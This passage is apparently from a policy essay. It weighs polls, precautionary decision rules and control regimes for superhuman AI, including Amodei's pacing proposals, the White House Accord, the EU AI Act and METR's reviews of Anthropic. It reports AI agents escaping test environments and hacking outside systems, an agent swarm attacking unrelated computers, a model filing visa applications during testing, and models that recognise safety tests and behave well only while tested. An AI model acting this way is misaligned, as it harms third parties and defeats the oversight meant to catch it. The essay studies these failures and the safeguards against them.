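| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never, 30%; only once confirmed safe and controllable, 34%; through normal business or as fast as possible, 16% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly? | Too quickly, 63%; about right, 19%; too slowly, 2%; not sure, 16% |
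| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation? | Ban, 63%; no regulation, 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails? | Ban, 21%; guardrails, 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they show they can control it? | Agree, 82%; disagree, 8% |
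| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |

Support for a ban fell from 63 per cent to 21 because the polls offered different alternatives to it. The margins of error are far too small to explain the fall: 2.2 percentage points for Bryson Gillette, 4.2 for the AI Policy Institute and 2.9 for AP-NORC. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute concludes that voters who choose a ban are mostly rejecting a lack of regulation.

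That reading is reasonable, but the comparison puts prohibition at a disadvantage. The ban would have covered every system more powerful than today's, not just superintelligence. The guardrails were supposed to stop AI from evading human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Voters who thought the guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban. Most voters also wanted companies to wait to build AI smarter than humans until they could control it, which would have the same result as a ban if companies never learned how.

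Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also find that most people want caution but disagree about how much. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported more support for a ban, though respondents to such a poll judge a summary of the bill, not its broad definition of superintelligence. At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

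Campaigners have overstated such results. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 per cent wanted it built as quickly as possible, but the rest included people content with normal business development and people with no settled view. In the same survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. At least 37 per cent must have supported both, so supporting one policy did not mean rejecting the other.

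The polls don't show whether young people are more cautious, as the comparison of life expectancies might suggest they are. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The questions covered AI in general, including jobs and schoolwork, and not what risk of death people would accept for a longer life.

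AI researchers are divided too. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent said it should. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was 5 per cent. Critics said the questions treated researchers as experts on the future, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four different wordings produced similar answers, one of which was 10 per cent.

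The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that existential threats were not their main concern about AI. This finding and the previous one can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because a researcher may put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Researchers cannot consent to the risk on everyone's behalf, so even a perfect survey of them could only help to inform the public's consent.

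A poll can show that a company lacks public permission, but it can hardly grant that permission. If most Americans want slower development, a company cannot claim that they have silently agreed to a race. But if 90 per cent of them favoured a launch, the other 10 per cent would still not have consented, and neither would anyone in India or Nigeria. A majority for prohibition gives legislators a good reason to act, but it doesn't settle the patient's objection either, and legislators still have to weigh evidence and minority interests that a short questionnaire leaves out. The same limits would apply to any poll used to show the "public buy-in" that the 2025 call requires before a ban ends.

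Many Americans do not trust the government to manage AI, even though they would rather have regulators than AI companies make the decisions. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and ranked the companies building it fourth. Yet about four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main party on AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

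## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

People making decisions about AI have no agreed probability of catastrophe to work from. Experts' estimates run from effectively zero to 99 per cent. Jones's and Bostrom's methods start from a stated risk, so their answers depend on which expert's estimate is used. A legislator needs a rule for acting on a danger that nobody can measure, and the choice of rule can affect the decision as much as the choice of expert.

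In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates the difference with an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next fifty years may be equally hard to estimate.

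An old suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and with AI the estimated risk depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If someone splits the second item into "AI cures most diseases" and "AI changes little", the risk falls to 33 per cent, even though there is no new evidence.

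A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A government that knew the reduction would be between 1 and 5 points could choose to delay without knowing the exact figure. But experts who think the risk is close to zero also think delay would barely reduce it, so the real range extends both above and below 0.7 points.

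### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

Hans Jonas, who had called progress optional in his 1969 essay, proposed a rule for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He thought traditional ethics assumed that people had limited power and that their actions had mostly short-term effects. He argued that technology had made these assumptions false and that a new duty was needed. Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility* summarises this duty as acting in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth". The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes a blunter version, that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in a gamble. The word "essence" also rules out a future in which people survive but no longer live as human beings.

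Jonas added a "heuristics of fear", which gives bad forecasts priority over good ones because people who wrongly believe a bad forecast lose a benefit, whereas people who wrongly believe a good one may lose everything.

John Harris, who defended the duty to support research, objected to this rule in a 2002 article with Søren Holm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they feared that anyone who always discounts reassuring evidence will end up with false beliefs, which may do more harm than good. An AI laboratory that ignored every good test result could not tell which of two systems was safer. Defenders reply that scientists seek the truth while regulators try to prevent harm, so they may use different standards of evidence. A regulator can act on a forecast of harm without believing it, just as drivers wear seat belts without expecting to crash.

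Jonas's duty is harder to apply when every option endangers humanity. He was mainly warning against gambling with human survival to improve people's lives. If advanced AI could also stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, refusing to build it would be a gamble too, so there would be bad forecasts for both building it and refusing.

### Weak and strong precaution

Jonas's book is widely seen as a foundation of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The best-known weak version, from the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

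This removes an excuse for doing nothing but gives no guidance on what to do. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls such versions a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands proof of harm before it will accept regulation. Regulators waited for such proof with asbestos and often got it too late to prevent severe damage.

Computer scientists writing in the newsletter AI Snake Oil made a similar demand in the debate over AI, arguing in 2024 that governments should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics, whose dangers they can only estimate.

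Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action and often shift the burden of proof. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and declared that those who propose a dangerous activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", a 2023 open letter, made a similar demand of AI laboratories.

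Even strong precaution need not mean prohibition. Sunstein uses the lawyer Richard Stewart's list of versions of the precautionary principle. One requires a margin of safety, which for an AI company might mean stopping well below the level at which tests had found dangerous abilities. Another requires the best available protective technology. Only the strictest bans an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

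### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends strong precaution for a narrower set of cases. He starts from the maximin rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In his example, one option leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the other to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose the second.

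As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. It prefers an option worth 7 or 6 to one worth 15 or 5, giving up a large possible gain to avoid a trivial loss. Gardiner therefore uses it only under four conditions, three of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people deciding care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
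3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) argued that climate change qualifies. He argued that people could care little for the gains from unlimited emissions, citing estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world output. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that at this cost Americans' incomes would take until 2062 to double, instead of 2060.

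AI clearly meets the third condition, since it might cause extinction. It probably meets the first as well, although Tokson thinks experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that someone builds superhuman AI, that it has the wrong goals and that it then wipes out humanity. His precedents are misbehaving AI systems and the species that humans have driven to extinction. But the total risk is 51 per cent if each step has an 80 per cent chance and 0.8 per cent if each has a 20 per cent chance, and the precedents do little to show which estimate is right.

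To show that the threat is realistic, Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more. That is on the high side, since the median in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5 per cent. Both figures are only informed guesses, but they show that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously.

The second condition is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Higher incomes alone might not matter much to people who are already rich, as Jones found in some versions of his model, but people care a great deal about cures. A ban on superintelligence would come close to meeting the condition only if specialised tools could deliver most of those cures. A two-year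 pause would come closer because, like Schelling's climate policy, it would mostly postpone the gains. But AI could still cause extinction after the pause, so a pause would not satisfy maximin.

Rawls also required the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. For a patient with a few weeks to live, a ban guarantees only an early death, which is also the worst that a launch could bring, so the patient has no maximin reason to prefer the ban. A healthy child, who has decades to lose, does have such a reason, as does anyone who considers the end of humanity worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

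The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a way around the second condition. He suggests that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction is the obvious candidate, but anyone who thinks no gain could outweigh extinction has already rejected the optimists' case without needing Gardiner's test.

Tokson recommends maximin for AI but uses it to support modest laws. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. Extinction would still have been possible under that law, so maximin, applied strictly, would favour a ban if the ban worked and did not create dangers as bad as those it removed.

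### A rule between the extremes

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) proposes a compromise between maximin and ordinary expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability alone. Her approach lets cautious people give extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones. In one version, they weight the best outcome by the square of its probability, so a 90 per cent chance of success counts as 81 per cent, and the 10 per cent chance of failure counts as 19 per cent.

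Suppose that caution guarantees a fairly good future, and that launching an AI brings either a better future or one worth nothing. The highest risk each rule would accept is:

| Rule | Success worth twice as much as caution | Success worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50% | 90% |
| Buchak's rule, with squared probabilities | 29% | 68% |
| Maximin | None | None |

Buchak believes that reasonable people can differ a good deal in how cautious they are. She argues that when policymakers don't know how cautious the affected people are, they should assume those people are as cautious as is reasonable. Her argument suits AI, since developers have asked almost nobody how much risk they would accept. However, she developed it for climate policy, where present people gain from emissions and future people bear much of the risk. With AI, the extra caution would harm dying patients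 who need the treatments it delays.

Buchak's rule still needs probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism. People may be unable to settle on a probability, or they may give bad outcomes more weight even when they know the odds. A regulator who has both reasons could apply Buchak's rule to a high but credible estimate of the risk from AI.

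Another rule, minimax regret, needs no probabilities but does count lost benefits. It favours the option whose worst possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the outcome and what the best choice would have achieved. If AI would bring 100 units of benefit when safe and 500 units of harm when unsafe, the worst regret is 500 after a launch and 100 after a ban, so the rule favours the ban. If the benefit were 1,000 units, the rule would favour a launch. Supporters of this rule also like measures that would help even if the feared disaster never came. For example, protecting hospitals' computers against AI attacks would also protect them from human hackers.

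### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each option creates some risk. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad medicines but delays good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, as Germany did. By the same logic, the principle would forbid both building advanced AI, which might kill everyone, and banning it, which might let people die of diseases it could have helped cure.

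He thinks people overlook this because they weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, trust nature too much and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The last bias could also lead people to underestimate the risk from AI, since nobody can remember a human extinction.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most formulations apply only to severe threats, and past cases suggest that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The economist Alan Randall adds that precautions must not raise the overall danger. A principle restricted to extinction would therefore apply to dangerous AI but not to delayed cures. But if AI might also prevent extinction, defenders would have to compare the risk of extinction with AI and without it, and the principle would begin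 to look like the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace.

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Randall answered that Peterson assumes people know all the outcomes and can compare their likelihoods, whereas precaution is meant for cases in which they can't. Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) extends Peterson's proofs to cases of deep uncertainty, which weakens Randall's answer.

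Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, pointed out in 2025 that a precautionary rule may permit each of a series of steps whose combined risk it would forbid. Suppose the rule applies only to risks above 1 per cent, and each new AI model carries a risk of 0.1 per cent. A regulator who judged the models one at a time would approve fifty of them, with a combined risk of about 5 per cent. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians would consider the combined risk, given how they have handled climate change. A legislature could set a limit on total risk, but regulators would then have to estimate how much each model added to the total.

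Sunstein is less hostile to precaution in *‘We simply do not know’* than he was in 2002. He still rejects maximin as a general rule. But when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including against AI, even if some prove unnecessary.

### The proactionary principle

In 2004, the philosopher Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits with technology), proposed the "proactionary principle" as an alternative to precaution. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. It also requires decision-makers to count the benefits a restriction loses as fully as the harms it prevents, and to keep restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of a danger.

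More's best argument is that people learn about a technology by using it, so halting it can prolong the uncertainty that prompted the halt. His example is gene therapy after a patient died in a 1999 trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks the regulators' reaction delayed the field by years, and that they could instead have improved informed consent or added safeguards and let research continue.

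Steve Fuller, a sociologist, and Veronika Lipinska, a lawyer, went further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They see taking risks as central to being human and want the state to encourage it and to compensate people harmed by experiments. The book's attempt to rehabilitate eugenics especially troubled critics.

Both versions work poorly when the risk is extinction. Gene therapists could learn from a patient's death because they and their other patients were still alive, and no state can compensate anyone after an extinction. More's demand for proportion also requires an estimate of probability, which is missing here. When experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, his principle favours development mainly because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it.

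### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, "option value". Suppose a company can launch an AI system now or wait five years, and cannot undo a launch. A safe system is worth 100 units now, but only 90 after the wait because some people will have died in the meantime. An unsafe system costs 500 units whenever the company launches it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, the options have these expected values:

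| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 |
| Launch now | 40 |
| Wait, learn for certain whether it is safe, and launch only if it is | 81 |
| Wait, use a test that catches half of unsafe systems, and launch if it passes | 56 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and launch anyway | 31 |
| Wait and learn for certain, but with a 60 per cent chance that the opportunity passes | 32 |

Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting for a reliable answer is worth twice as much as launching now. The option value is 50 units, the difference in value between waiting with a reliable answer and waiting without one. It equals the expected loss the company avoids because it can still cancel the launch.

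The example used a 10 per cent risk, but waiting for a reliable answer is best at any risk above about 2 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent can therefore agree to wait without settling their disagreement. With the weaker test, waiting is best only between about 4 and 26 per cent. Above that range, even a system that passed the test would be too dangerous to launch.

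Waiting is the worse choice if the company learns nothing from it, because the company faces the same risk later for a smaller benefit. This could easily happen with AI, and Amodei thinks it would have happened during a pause in 2023. In the example, a test must catch at least 18 per cent of unsafe systems to justify the wait.

Waiting is also the worse choice if the opportunity is likely to pass. An AI that could have stopped a pandemic is worth much less once the pandemic is over. In the example, even a perfect test does not justify waiting if the opportunity has more than about a 50 per cent chance of disappearing.

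More's advice to learn by doing works best when mistakes are reversible. If the company could switch off an unsafe system after losing only 20 units, launching now would be worth 88, more than waiting for a perfect test. With much ordinary software, companies can release a flawed program and repair it later. The case for waiting is strongest for a system that might resist being switched off or do irreparable damage before anyone noticed.

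Governments can use the same argument to put off regulation. *‘We simply do not know’* quotes official guidance for American regulators that suggested postponing a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs too. Postponing a law does little harm while no dangerous launch is near, but once a company has launched a system that cannot be withdrawn, it is too late to prevent the launch. By contrast, legislators can usually repeal a law that proves unnecessary.

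## How control of AI risks works and how well it is working

Delaying a launch helps only if someone can find out whether the system is dangerous and will act on the answer. A control regime is meant to ensure both. Companies keep developing AI, but each advance must pass tests and outside checks, and someone must be ready to stop it when a result is bad.

### From risk assessment to withdrawal

Imagine that a company has just trained a model more capable than any before it. Under a typical regime, the model goes through six steps:

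| Step | Who usually decides | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | The company's staff, under a policy the company wrote | Nobody tests for a danger that is missing from the assessment. |
| Test the model | The company, sometimes with a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute | A dangerous model passes, or a safe one waits for nothing. |
| Let outsiders check | Evaluators or auditors whom the company invites or hires | They endorse evidence they had no means of checking. |
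| Set conditions for release | The company's leaders, within whatever the law requires | The safeguards guard against the wrong misuse. |
| Monitor use | The company | Harm continues unnoticed. |
| Withdraw the model or slow down | The company, or a regulator with the legal power to order it | The decision comes after the damage. |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of the first step. The company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons include that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows of would do little expected harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the rest. Such an assessment has no single score, so outsiders who want to check it have to follow the reasoning.

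Anthropic also says it could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they grow.

Release is a less important checkpoint than it appears in the table. Anthropic considers a catastrophe more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to address the internal risk, so Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally.

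A safety test can pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches four of those five but also fails a tenth of the safe ones. About 1.2 per cent of the models that pass are then dangerous, down from 5 per cent before testing. But if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only one of the five, the figure is about 4.5 per cent and the test makes little difference.

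False alarms might also lead a company under commercial pressure to make a habit of dismissing bad results. In the first case, about seven in ten of the models that fail are safe, so a company that called every failure a false alarm would usually be correct.

Several checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If a test, an auditor and a monitoring system each independently miss a fifth of dangerous models, fewer than one in a hundred will get past all three. But if the same deceptive behaviour fools all three, a fifth will still get through.

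The last step depends on where the model is. A company can quickly stop offering a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) have been stolen or are available for anyone to download.

### Why Amodei decided to slow down

Dario Amodei had argued for rules of this kind for years without wanting slower development. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

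Nobody was hurt in that incident and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei was alarmed by the prospect of similar behaviour in a more capable system. He feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He refused to treat it as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

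He thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan for gaining that time has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
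2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step lets outsiders check the others. If a company announces that it has slowed down, outsiders who see only its products cannot tell whether it has. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the evaluators it has since brought in include SecureBio, Accenture, and METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models.

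### Five principles for a law

The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines American legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The first three would make existing good practice mandatory, while the last two would restrict how fast a company may move even if it had broken no other rule.

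Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, an AI would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. He proposes drawing a line between the two by having a company wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

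Amodei offers two methods for pacing AI development. A law could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block them from training and deploying new models until they have developed matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second method because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that wants to resume training has to solve the safety problem first, whereas a limit on computing power applies equally to careful and careless companies. The second method's weakness is that somebody must judge whether the safeguards match the models. Amodei suggests giving that power to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

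Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He thinks obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees on both points but adds that liability is not enough by itself. Courts award damages only after the harm occurs, which is too late if the harm is extinction.

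### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no particular incident prompted the delay and the company will wait longer if its safety work has not progressed enough. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving from building more capable models to alignment, security and monitoring, joining dozens who moved earlier. The company also held back some releases until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

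These decisions slowed Anthropic down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Rojas notes that smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Patients lose little from a delay of this length. If one company's six-week delay held back the whole field equally, the threshold of 0.7 percentage points for a year's delay would fall to about 0.08 percentage points. Rivals keep working, so the loss to patients and the benefit of the delay are probably both smaller.

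Anthropic's own speed limit is much weaker than the one it wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this almost too small to discuss. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and assumed Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, a figure he changed to 85 after the second essay.

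Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remain before a company can no longer stop its AI, which he considers an optimistic guess, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would add a total of 84 days. The same calculation for the law Amodei proposes gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. Amodei says a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so by his standard the law might be enough, but Anthropic's experiment clearly isn't.

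Both totals assume that each wait delays the next generation by the full length of the wait. A company that would have spent those weeks on testing anyway would lose less time, and researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He therefore sides with those who want the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise public awareness. Amodei's answer is what he calls the "race to the top". In the second essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

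This is a plausible way to spread a practice that requires little sacrifice. It is less likely to spread one that makes a company lose its lead, because a rival can then gain more by not copying it. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Why he would not stop

Amodei rejects a pause because, in his view, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, humanity would lose great benefits, and careful developers can make AI safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that careful developers could not do so.

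The last reason is the basis of his case for control. Amodei complains that people often treat the chance of an AI disaster as fixed, when it depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. This is a fair criticism of calculations that start from a single probability. The risk might be 20 per cent under careless development but 2 per cent under careful development, and a government choosing only between a launch and a ban would then overlook the best option, careful development.

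Even if people's choices affect a risk, the available choices may not be enough to make it small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that they are enough without arguing for it. He accepts that good practice solves most problems with today's systems, apart from their social and economic effects. Supporters of prohibition doubt that the same practices would still work on a system far more capable than the people supervising it.

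### A voluntary accord and a binding law

One existing arrangement for controlling AI risks is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original text set no dates.

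On 3 December the Trump administration's AI task force met the companies and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a kind of failure that made news in the summer.

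A company could meet all these deadlines without changing any of its models. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose the auditors and write the internal standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

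Voluntary promises can still have consequences. A company that misrepresented an audit to its customers or shareholders might be sued for deceiving them, and the government can build on an agreement companies have already accepted. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action after a model being tested at Anthropic submitted visa applications, according to the State Department.

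The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines prohibition with control. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and, in most circumstances, using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. A ban on apps that make fake nude images of people took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Other uses, such as screening job applicants, count as high-risk and remain legal under strict conditions. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

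The Act's bans apply to particular uses of AI, and none covers superintelligence. The Act also sets no limit on how capable a company's AI may become, so Europe has chosen control rather than prohibition for frontier models.

| | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, for six companies | Binding on companies that offer AI in the EU |
| Who checks frontier models | Company teams, auditors the companies hire and board committees | The companies first, then the European Commission, which may evaluate models itself |
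| Penalties | None | For general-purpose models, fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on access to the market |
| Position in early December 2026 | First deadlines still to come | Commission's powers over general-purpose models in force since 2 August; main duties for high-risk uses postponed |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponed duties will take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Binding law can therefore also be slow, and the delay gives companies more time to lobby against the duties before they take effect.

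The Commission's powers over frontier models may soon face their first serious test. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) cites lawyers who argue that this exemption covers testing. If they are right, Europe's binding law does not cover the stage where these failures occurred, and where Anthropic itself expects more of the danger than in use by customers.

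### What outside reviewers found

The best public evidence on the accuracy of a company's risk assessment comes from METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

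That reason will hold only while capabilities stay limited, and Amodei says they are growing faster than ever. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

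Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal report, without deeper access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The publication of such critical findings counts in favour of the arrangement, though a reviewer who depends on the company's goodwill may get less of it next time.

METR conducted a second review in November on better terms. It received extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model crosses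 it, and here the company and its reviewers disagreed despite seeing much the same evidence.

### What the tests and searches missed

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how monitoring can fail and then improve. In July, after scanning about 141,000 test records, it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The scan had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January.

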